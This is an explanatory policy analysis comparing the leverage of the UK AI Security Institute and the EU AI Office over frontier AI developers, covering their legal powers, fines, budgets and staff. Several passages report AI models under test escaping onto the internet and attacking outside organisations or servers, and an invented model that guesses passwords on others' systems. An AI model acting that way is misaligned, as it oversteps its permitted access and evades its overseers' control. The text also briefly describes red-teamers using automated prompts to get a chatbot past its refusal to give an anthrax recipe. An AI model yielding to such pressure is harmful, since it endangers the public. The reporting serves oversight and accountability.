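# The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office: Which Has More Leverage over Frontier AI Developers?

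## The two bodies and what counts as leverage

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the European Union's AI Office both deal with the risks of advanced AI. AISI is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models by agreement with the companies that build them, but they cannot order those companies to do anything. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises companies under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026 it has had enforcement powers backed by fines.

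Both bodies deal with much the same companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Other governments have a stake in which design works better. Australia, Canada, France, India and Japan are among the countries that have formed institutes similar to AISI, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), but few of them have a law like the EU's.

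### A research institute and a regulator

AISI goes back to a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even them. That November, he announced an AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park. The institute took over safety research and model testing from the Frontier AI Taskforce. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building up British capabilities, stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. From the start, the government separated the study of AI's dangers from the promotion of AI, although ministers also hoped that safer AI would spread faster.

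The founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives the institute the job of making it less likely that sudden progress in AI catches Britain or the rest of the world off guard. The institute would test advanced systems, do research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public on a voluntary basis. Ministers said plainly that it is not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. A company could therefore receive an alarming report from the institute and launch the model the next day without breaching any duty to the institute.

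In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and put more weight on threats to national security. techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) traces this shift through the institute's research plans. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves him and his ministers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI's mission is now to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of AI, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page.

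The clearest recent example of AISI doing that job came on 30 November 2026, when it published a letter to Burnham from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs the same day. The directors believed, with a good deal of stated uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", as quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also announced that Burnham was offering companies AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models. He could only make an offer through AISI, though the institute claims some influence over companies. On its home page, the AI Security Institute describes itself as working with developers and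 others to affect how they develop AI.

The AI Office is a little younger. The Commission created it through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect that February. Negotiators had reached a political agreement on the AI Act the previous December. The Act did not enter into force until August 2024, but the Commission wanted staff working on it early. The Office is part of the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, not an independent agency, and it follows that directorate's annual plan. Its staff investigate possible breaches and help prepare decisions, which the Commission then takes.

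Under the same Decision, the Office has a second job, to "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" and help the EU compete. Its organisation chart reflects both jobs. Of the six units listed in the European Commission's *European AI Office*, one handles AI safety and one handles regulation and compliance, while the other four have names like "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination" and "AI for Societal Good". The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) calls the mandate "broader than enforcement alone" and adds that the Office represents the Commission on AI in international forums.

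It is hard to tell from the founding documents whether the double role weakens the regulator. Officials who want European firms to adopt AI might hesitate to punish the companies whose models those firms would use, but developers might also talk to them more freely. This uncertainty is a reason to examine how the Office uses its powers as well as what they are.

### Models, thresholds and tests

A *frontier developer* is a company that builds AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A model is the trained software that takes in text or images and produces a response, while ChatGPT is a product that contains a model. The distinction matters in law because other firms can sell thousands of products that contain the same model.

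The AI Act has a category for *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, tell the firms that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report that draws on the Commission's guidance, lists these as the basic duties.

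A *systemic-risk model* is a general-purpose model capable enough that its failures could cause widespread damage. Its provider has extra duties to test it, including by deliberately attacking it, to assess and reduce its risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect it against cyber threats. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Ten thousand processors, each performing a quadrillion operations per second, would take just under two weeks to do that many. The threshold is a crude proxy for danger, since two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ a good deal in what they can do, but a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model.

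A *pre-deployment test* is an outside body's test of a model before its developer releases it, while the developer can still change the model, hold it back or limit who gets it. Testers usually examine what the model can do and, separately, how well its *safeguards* hold. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking harmful actions. In a demonstration for The New York Times, AISI staff asked a chatbot for help making anthrax, and it refused. They then got past its safeguards with an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and the model, which already had the knowledge, eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe.

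A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, the tests it went through and the risks that remain. A *safety framework* is the developer's published set of rules on which capabilities trigger which precautions. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the framework might commit the company to keep it off the market until stronger safeguards are ready. If an outside body's finding led a company to change something, the system card is a natural place to look for an acknowledgement, though the company decides what goes into it.

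### Leverage and its signs

Leverage is a change in what a developer does that would not have happened without the oversight body. That condition is hard to establish because companies also change their conduct when customers complain, competitors act first, or their own engineers find a flaw. If a developer was about to fix a flaw anyway, a government report on it counts as leverage only to the extent that it brought the fix forward.

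Nobody can observe what a company would have done without AISI or the AI Office, but its actual conduct is easier to see. Six things a developer might do are worth looking for, ranked roughly from weak to strong by how much they burden the company.

1. The developer grants access to a model. This is cheap and may even pay, since the company gets skilled testers at public expense and can tell customers that a government has looked.
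2. The developer hands over information that it would otherwise keep to itself, such as internal test results or an account of how it trained the model.
3. The developer fixes a fault that the body reported.
4. The developer changes its own rules, for instance the thresholds in its safety framework. Such a change reaches every later model too.
5. The developer delays a model or restricts who may use it, and so gives up revenue and perhaps ground to a competitor.
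6. The developer pays a penalty.

The order is rough, and fines, the last item, are an odd sign of leverage. A fine is strong evidence that a regulator has power but fairly weak evidence that anybody's models are safer, because a company can pay it and change nothing. AISI also has no power to impose one. Simply counting signs of leverage would favour the EU AI Office on fines and AISI on access, more because of how governments designed the two bodies than because of what developers have done differently. Repairs, changed rules and delays allow a fairer comparison because either body could, in principle, bring them about.

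One of these signs alone does not show who caused the change, but three checks help. The first is whether the body acted before the developer decided on the change, which may have been well before the developer announced it. The second is whether the developer names the body when explaining the change. The third is whether another cause would explain the change just as well.

Anthropic is a good test case. On Saturday 28 November 2026, Burnham spoke to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and pressed him on what the company was seeing in its research. On Monday 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage in the development of its latest model by six weeks, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report. A delay is near the top of the scale, but the Prime Minister and the institute that briefs him may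 not have caused it.

The checks do not show that the call or AISI caused the delay. The order of events fits, but two days is a short time for a decision of that size, and Anthropic may have made it earlier. The Associated Press reports that the company wanted to strengthen the model's safety, and does not mention the call or AISI as the cause. During the summer Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked the company for information about such episodes, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Pressure from Brussels could explain the delay about as well as pressure from London, so this evidence is not enough to credit either body. A fuller explanation from Anthropic could change that.

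Smaller changes are easier to trace. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, the staff who play the part of attackers, told The New York Times what companies do after his team finds a way round their safeguards and passes on the results: "They try to fix it, report something back to us". The sequence is short and the repair answers a particular report, so another cause is less likely. But this is the institute's own account, and a company's testers may have found the same fault in the same week. Measuring leverage seems to be difficult in general because the changes that are easiest to credit to an outside body tend to be those that demand the least of the developer.

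### Power as a threat

The AI Office's leverage is also hard to measure because a regulator can change a company's conduct without using its powers. When officials send a formal demand and the company answers it, they have used a power, and the letters and dates are on record. When a company publishes a document because it expects such a demand, the threat of that power has worked, but the only record may be of a company obeying the law. An absence of fines is therefore consistent with every developer fearing the Commission and with none of them fearing it.

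The AI Office sent its first requests for information, which are formal demands that a provider hand over documents or answers, in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Mondaq reports that one batch went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the Office about compliance. Some of the companies left out of that batch presumably acted early because they expected the Office to gain these powers. Others may have published for their own reasons, and the list of recipients doesn't show which companies did so.

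The timing of providers' publications offers partial evidence of the AI Act's influence. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until exactly a year later, so any change the Act caused in that year came from providers' expectations. A surge of documents just before August 2026 would point to fear of enforcement, while steady publication from the start would suggest that the duty itself was enough or that the companies had meant to publish anyway.

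Developers also have less reason to change anything in advance if they expect the Commission to back down from its threats. In early December 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg also warned that proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of aiming its technology laws at American firms.

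AISI cannot penalise developers, but it can still put some pressure on them. Its staff can publish findings or take them to ministers, who could ask Parliament for a law. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described a better understanding of the risks as the first step towards shaping the UK's rules for AI. A company that wants to keep those rules light has a motive to cooperate with AISI, though that motive is even harder to document than fear of a fine.

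### What the evidence can carry

Each type of evidence on the two bodies tends to have its own weakness. Legal texts set out what officials may demand, but a power can go unused for years. Administrative records show each body's money and staff, but a well-funded team can still do work that no developer acts on. Reports of model tests usually describe the fault and omit what the company did about it. Signatures on the code of practice, the voluntary document of July 2025 that providers can follow to show they meet the AI Act's duties, are public and easy to count, yet a company may sign a text that describes what it already does. Developers' own documents come from the only people who know why the company changed course, and those people have an interest in how the change is explained. Case histories put events in order, but there are few of them, most are recent, and several causes usually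 overlapped. Experts can argue about what would have happened otherwise, which no document records, though many of them have ties to one side or the other. For example, Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the institute.

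## What the law lets each body demand

If a developer refuses to cooperate, AISI can only ask again, whereas the AI Office can take a series of formal steps that ends in a fine or exclusion from the EU market.

### The duties behind the demands

Most of what the AI Office can demand follows from duties that developers already have. Article 53 of the AI Act sets the basic duties for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a developer must keep an up-to-date technical file on how it trained and tested the model and on its evaluation results, and must give the file to the AI Office on request. The file must exist before anyone asks for it, so a company that says it has no such record admits a breach.

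Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights (the numbers set by training that make the model work), don't have to keep this file. The exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the most capable class. Article 53 also gives developers a general duty to cooperate with the Commission.

Article 55 places extra, broadly worded duties on providers of systemic-risk models. They must assess risks including those that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, according to the copy of the law in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and made clear that filing one is not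 an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Neither article limits what a model may be able to do. A provider has to "assess and mitigate" the risk that its model helps someone attack a power grid, but the Act has no figure for how much risk may remain. Developers can follow the code of practice to show that they have done enough. Those that follow neither the code nor a European standard can choose their own method, but they must show the Commission that it is an "alternative adequate means of compliance" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

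The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class, which carries the extra duties, even if the developer used fewer than 10^25 computing operations to train it, and a developer above that threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the Act. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. The extra time probably matters less to frontier developers than to others, because frontier developers replace their models so often.

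### One case from first request to fine

An invented case helps show how the AI Office's powers fit together. Halden, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion a year, has one systemic-risk model on the EU market. A Danish software firm that has built a product on the model notices that the model has been guessing passwords on other people's servers while doing tasks for customers.

The AI Office could learn of this from other firms or from Halden's own staff. Article 89 of the Act gives firms that build on a model the right to complain about its provider, according to Mondaq. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Office has launched a channel for those firms and a confidential whistleblower tool, which Halden's staff could use.

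The warning might also come from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Office and who had held their first meeting by early August 2026. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the alert to name a contact at the provider and give the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing the AI Board, where the member states sit, the Commission "may" then use its powers. The wording is a little stronger in a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, under which alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 163*). But recitals do not create duties, so the Commission can decide not to act on an alert.

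In Halden's case, the Office may first open a structured dialogue with the company before the Commission formally requests information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The article sets no minimum time for a reply. Suppose Halden gets four weeks, and its lawyers send the technical file but leave out an internal report on the password guessing. Halden is responsible for the omission even though its lawyers wrote the answer, and the omission alone can lead to a fine.

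The Office finds Halden's answer inadequate and turns to its power to evaluate the model itself. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows this, after the Office consults the AI Board, if the Office has too little information to judge compliance or is investigating a systemic risk. Halden's omission meets the first condition, and the password guessing probably meets the second.

The EU AI Act mentions access to a model through programming interfaces, which let outside software send it questions, and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, also lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the machines that run it, and any level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Without that rule, the company could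 see which attacks the evaluators tried and defend against only those.

The Commission can hire outside experts to do the work. It must check whether they have had contracts with Halden or any other provider over at least the previous twelve months, and Halden may object that an expert isn't independent. Experts may struggle to pass that check, because people who know how to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them.

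Suppose the evaluators find that Halden's model guesses passwords whenever a task gets stuck. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can then ask Halden to take steps to comply with the law, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Halden can face a fine if it ignores the request.

Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Article 53 and Article 54, which makes providers outside the EU appoint a representative there, but oddly not with Article 55. To make Halden reduce a systemic risk, the Commission would therefore seem to need an evaluation that gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It could still fine Halden for breaching Article 55 without such an evaluation, because the fining power covers all the relevant rules. The only condition on restricting or withdrawing a model is that the step be "necessary and appropriate",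 so on a literal reading the Commission could take its harshest measure more easily than a milder one. A court might not accept that reading, because EU law generally requires officials to act proportionately.

Halden can still settle the case by offering commitments during a structured dialogue, for instance that the model will not connect to outside servers unless a person approves. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition cases, where companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour. Halden would pay nothing, but it would have changed how its model works and would be legally bound to keep the change. If it broke its promise, the Commission could reopen the case.

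Suppose instead that Halden offers nothing and carries on, and the Commission opens formal proceedings, the step it was reportedly preparing against Anthropic and OpenAI in early December 2026. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, Halden has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. Its outside lawyers can read the Commission's file under a duty of confidentiality. The Commission then has five years from the end of the breach to decide on and impose a fine. Each formal step, even a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time in court.

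The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent, there must be a risk of serious damage, and the company must appear to have broken the Act. This power comes from the implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted itself under a mandate to set detailed arrangements and safeguards. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act don't mention this power. A developer could argue that blocking a launch is more than a procedural detail, and the Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

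The Office has some extra powers over finished products. Where one company makes both a model and the chatbot that runs on it, the Office also supervises the chatbot, and in that role it can inspect the company's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such powers for models.

### How large the fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million.

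| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine | Fine as share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million | 37.5% |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |

Halden, with turnover of €2 billion, could be fined up to €60 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion. In theory, a start-up would have more to fear, since the fixed amount could exceed its annual revenue. Fines for breaching the Act's transparency rules are capped at the lower of the two figures for smaller firms, but Article 101 has no such relief for small makers of general-purpose models. The Commission must still keep a fine proportionate, so a small company would be unlikely to pay the maximum.

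Published accounts differ on the maximum fines. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that fail to answer a request for information or refuse access to a model. The European Commission's *Article 101* puts these failures under the same 3% ceiling as any other breach. Mondaq traces the 1% figure to Article 99, which covers companies that give false information about AI systems to national authorities or certifying bodies. Some news reports give a maximum of 7%, but that is the Act's ceiling for banned practices, such as AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways.

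A lower maximum fine for concealment could encourage a company to hide a breach. If Halden could pay at most €20 million for concealing its internal report and €60 million for the breach that the report reveals, it might decide that concealment was worth the risk. With a single ceiling, it risks a fine of up to €60 million either way, and it might be held liable for both the concealment and the breach.

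The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it must take into account any commitments the company made, including those in the code of practice. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The ceiling is based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind a company that is growing fast. If Halden's turnover tripled to €6 billion in the year of the decision, the ceiling would still be €60 million.

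For many developers, losing the EU market would probably hurt more than the fine. If Halden earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, withdrawing its only model would cost it about €400 million a year. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, sees market restriction as one of the strongest tools in the Act, but says a provider can claim to have fixed the problem, or to have shut the model down and moved to another.

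The Commission has publicly confirmed using only its power to request information. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says the rules have already forced providers to hand over information, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express. He declined to give details, so outsiders know what the Commission could ask for but not what the companies sent.

### What AISI can ask for

No Act of Parliament gives AISI the right to see a model, read a document or delay a release. In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, recalled that laws to protect children in mills achieved little until the state created a factory inspectorate in 1833, and he praised AISI as the kind of expert institution Britain needs now (Narayan, 2026). But AISI has no law to enforce and no right of entry, whereas the 1833 inspectors had both.

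AISI relies on agreements instead of legal powers. The British government has signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The parties agree in fairly general terms to cooperate, for example by sharing technical information and doing research together. Google DeepMind's memorandum also includes access for AISI's researchers to its models and data. The memorandums are not legally binding, and either side can leave.

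If a company withheld its next model, AISI could complain publicly, but that might make the company and others less willing to share models. The Commission doesn't depend on developers' goodwill in the same way, at least in theory.

The British government has promised to change this. Labour's 2024 election manifesto proposed binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, repeated the idea without naming a bill. Late that year Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said legislation would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. The legislation was then delayed, and as of early December 2026 Parliament has passed no frontier AI law.

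The nearest thing to legislation is the government's October 2026 statement, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that it would consider stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill regime. That regime is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. One idea is a way to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, including cases where an AI system evades human control. Ministers have not settled the details, which they said they would work out with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them".

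That last phrase suggests the duty to report might fall on hospitals and power companies more than on AI developers. If so, AISI might learn more about accidents in Britain without gaining any leverage over the companies whose models caused them. The rules might not cover an incident inside a developer's own laboratory. The government could still write the rules differently, since Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

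On the same day Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This was advice from a British minister, but the Commission can order much the same thing and fine a developer that does not comply.

### Models that nobody has released yet

Working by consent gives AISI one advantage. A company can show it a model at any stage, even if the law doesn't cover models still in testing. For the AI Office, it is unclear whether the law covers such models. The question became urgent in 2026, when developers disclosed that models under test had got into the systems of outside organisations.

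The Act's definitions weaken the case for the Office, because they exclude a general-purpose model while its developer uses it for research, development or prototyping before placing it on the market. Two articles of the Act contain this exclusion, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, and the Commission's own questions and answers state that such activities "are not subject to this regulation". Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply before then.

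The Commission nonetheless takes a broad view of when the Act applies. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which would cover months of work before release. Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law against any provider from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The Commission has also acted on this view to some degree, acknowledging that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident during testing in May 2026.

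Regnier's condition seems to come from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to a significant impact on the EU market. But that definition describes the kind of harm the law is concerned with, not which models the law covers. A model outside the Act can still do harm that the Act describes.

Whether the AI Office can question a developer about an incident during testing probably depends on what the developer does next with the model. Suppose a new model breaks into a server in Lyon while Halden is testing it, and Halden releases the model in the EU three months later. The Commission would then have a strong legal basis to act. Under Recital 97, quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), the research exclusion does not remove the duty to comply once a model reaches the market. Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, so the Office could ask Halden what it did about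 the break-in.

The critics' argument is strongest if Halden scraps the model instead, because the model is never released and so the duties don't apply. The Commission could ask about Halden's older model, which is on the market, but the one that broke into the server would be gone.

Halden might also use the model only inside the company, for example to write code. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models a company never releases publicly. Recital 97 gives her some support, because it exempts models used for purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps build Halden's commercial products might fail that test, and so might one that gets into someone else's server.

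The Commission can use its interim power to keep a model off the market before launch, but only if the company appears to have infringed the Act. A company could reply that an unreleased model cannot infringe the Act yet.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the current rules have "legislative gaps", do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected. Their complaint follows the EU's decision to shelve a separate law on AI liability, which would have made it easier to hold providers to account for harm their tools cause. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended that decision in October 2026 after lawmakers asked it to revive the law.

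The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because the Commission is talking about what it can do to the developer, while the four lawmakers are also talking about what the victim can do. If the Commission fined Halden €60 million over the break-in, the owner of the server in Lyon would get none of it. Benifei himself told Soares in September that the AI Office already has strong powers over models "placed on the EU market" but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. That is compatible with a gap in its powers over models that have not yet been placed on the market.

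Only the Court of Justice can give a binding answer on whether the Act covers unreleased models. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models set out how it intends to enforce the Act, but they have no legal force, as its *General FAQ* acknowledges. The Court will probably not consider the question until a developer refuses a demand about an unreleased model and challenges the fine. That developer would have to argue in public that the law did not apply on the day its model escaped, and many companies might find it easier to answer the Commission's questions.

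## Budgets and technical staff

AISI has more technical staff than the AI Office and probably more money, though the Commission's figures are too incomplete to show how much more. The AI Office needs technical staff to read the files developers submit in response to information requests and notice what they left out, while AISI needs people who know how to attack the models developers give it access to.

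### AISI's money since 2023

AISI began with £100 million, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The sum dates from the 2023 taskforce, and Transformer does not say how many years it had to last.

The record is clearer from the financial year 2025/26, which began in April 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AISI until July 2026, allocated it £66 million for that year from its research budget. DSIT planned £60 million a year for the next four years, or £240 million in all. Before any extra money arrived, the government therefore meant to cut AISI's annual budget by 9% and hold it flat while prices rose. With inflation at 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. AISI has advertised £66 million "per financial year" on its website, but that figure matches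 only 2025/26.

The £240 million is a single sum that appears in three government documents, so adding the figures together would overstate it. Ministers announced it in the June 2025 Spending Review as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. It appears again in DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* and in the department's annual accounts of July 2026, where DSIT (2026) calls it "continued investment".

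The £120 million that the Chancellor, John Healey, announced in October 2026, just before his Budget, does look new. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes it as additional, as does *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology industry's trade body, techUK. Neither gives the period it covers, although the Treasury spread a smaller grant for another institute "over the next three years".

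If the £120 million covers the three years from April 2027, AISI's budget rises from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it covers all four years of the settlement, the budget rises to £90 million a year. Three years is perhaps more likely, since the current financial year was already half over when Healey spoke, but that is a guess.

AISI has also left the department whose plans include the £60 million a year. By September 2026 the AI minister worked in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the address on the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter to him, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The money presumably moved with AISI to the Cabinet Office.

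### How many people work at AISI

According to Transformer, AISI said in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. By July 2026 it had "over a 100" technical staff, according to DSIT's top official, Emran Mian. AISI gives the same figure on its website, and both almost certainly come from a single count by the institute. Many web pages still give a figure of about 30, which is years out of date.

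| Period | Money | All staff | Technical staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | £100m, number of years not given | – | – | Transformer |
| 2025/26 | £66m | about 250 (August 2025) | about 90 (August 2025) | DSIT for money, Transformer for staff |
| 2026/27 | £60m planned | – | over 100 (July 2026) | DSIT for money, DSIT for staff |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £60m a year planned | – | – | DSIT |
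| Not given | £120m extra | – | – | HM Treasury |

AISI gives no separate count of staff who work on frontier models. Nearly all of its technical work concerns advanced AI, so its total technical headcount is the closest substitute. That total overstates the number who test models for developers, because AISI also researches how to make models behave as intended, how AI might influence people's opinions, and how society can cope with wider use of AI.

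Pay probably takes up less than two thirds of AISI's £66 million budget, before payroll taxes. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an August 2026 advertisement for a job running research programmes, lists a top salary of £145,000. The employer's pension contribution comes to about £21,600 at that level. If all 250 staff cost that much, which they surely don't, the bill would be about £42 million. Some of the rest of the budget goes on grants to outside researchers, and much of what remains presumably goes on computing and contractors.

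### Reconciling the AI Office's numbers

The AI Office has no comparable series of budget papers, and the Commission does not appear to publish a separate budget line for it. The figure in circulation is €46.5 million, which Transformer took from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. Transformer says AISI's first £100 million is more than double that figure, but gives no period for either sum.

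The comparison is fairly useless without knowing how many years the AI Office's €46.5 million covers. At Transformer's exchange rates, AISI's £66 million for 2025/26 is worth about €75 million. That is about 1.6 times the AI Office's budget if the €46.5 million was for a single year, and more than six times its annual budget if the money had to last four years.

The Commission's staff numbers are better, once it is clear which people each one counts.

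| Date | All staff | Staff on the AI Act or frontier models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 on the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | – | Transformer |
| Shortly before August 2026 | more than 140 | more than 40 in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds | Pisonero Hernández |
| Around 2 August 2026 | – | 71 in the safety unit and the compliance unit together | Politis |
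| During 2027 | – | about 40 more posts in those two units | Politis |

The earliest count comes from *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), an article by a German member of the European Parliament who wanted a much larger Office. The firmest count comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, in a reply to a parliamentary question reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The figure of 71 comes from a Cypriot news report, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis).

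The AI Office has more than 140 staff. Of these, 71 work in the two units that enforce the rules for general-purpose models, with more than 40 in the safety unit and about 30 in the unit for regulation and compliance. The other 70 or so work elsewhere in the Office, much of which promotes AI or coordinates policy. Comparing AISI's 250 staff with the Office's 140 therefore overstates the Office's relative capacity, since about half of the 140 do work that AISI does not do.

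The AI Office has grown more slowly than the Commission planned. The Commission originally meant the Office to have 140 people, 60 of them existing Commission staff, and hoped to fill the other 80 posts by the end of 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?*. In autumn 2025 the Office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. In 2026 Virkkunen still gave the total as "more than 140". Either the Commission hired fewer people than it planned or others left while it was hiring.

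Reports of the Office's new posts differ. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), published on 31 July 2026, described an expansion of the Office by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. Politis describes about 40 contract posts in the two enforcement units, which the Commission expects to become available during 2027. These are probably the same jobs. Forkast, a less reliable source, gives 8 September 2026 as the deadline for applications. If that is right, most of the posts were still unfilled when the Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August.

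If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people by the end of 2027. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph, who cites the recommendation, does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at the number, so it is unclear how much weight it deserves. The recommendation covers only supervisory staff, while the Commission's 2025 target of 160 covered the whole Office.

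Growing from 111 to 160 staff would take about 16 more people a year for three years. The whole Office added about 40 in the nine months after December 2024, so the pace looks feasible if the Commission provides the money. The Office's workload is also growing, because it now supervises AI built into very large online platforms as well as model makers' own chatbots. Some of the new staff will work on the AI in those platforms.

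### Pay, passports and empty chairs
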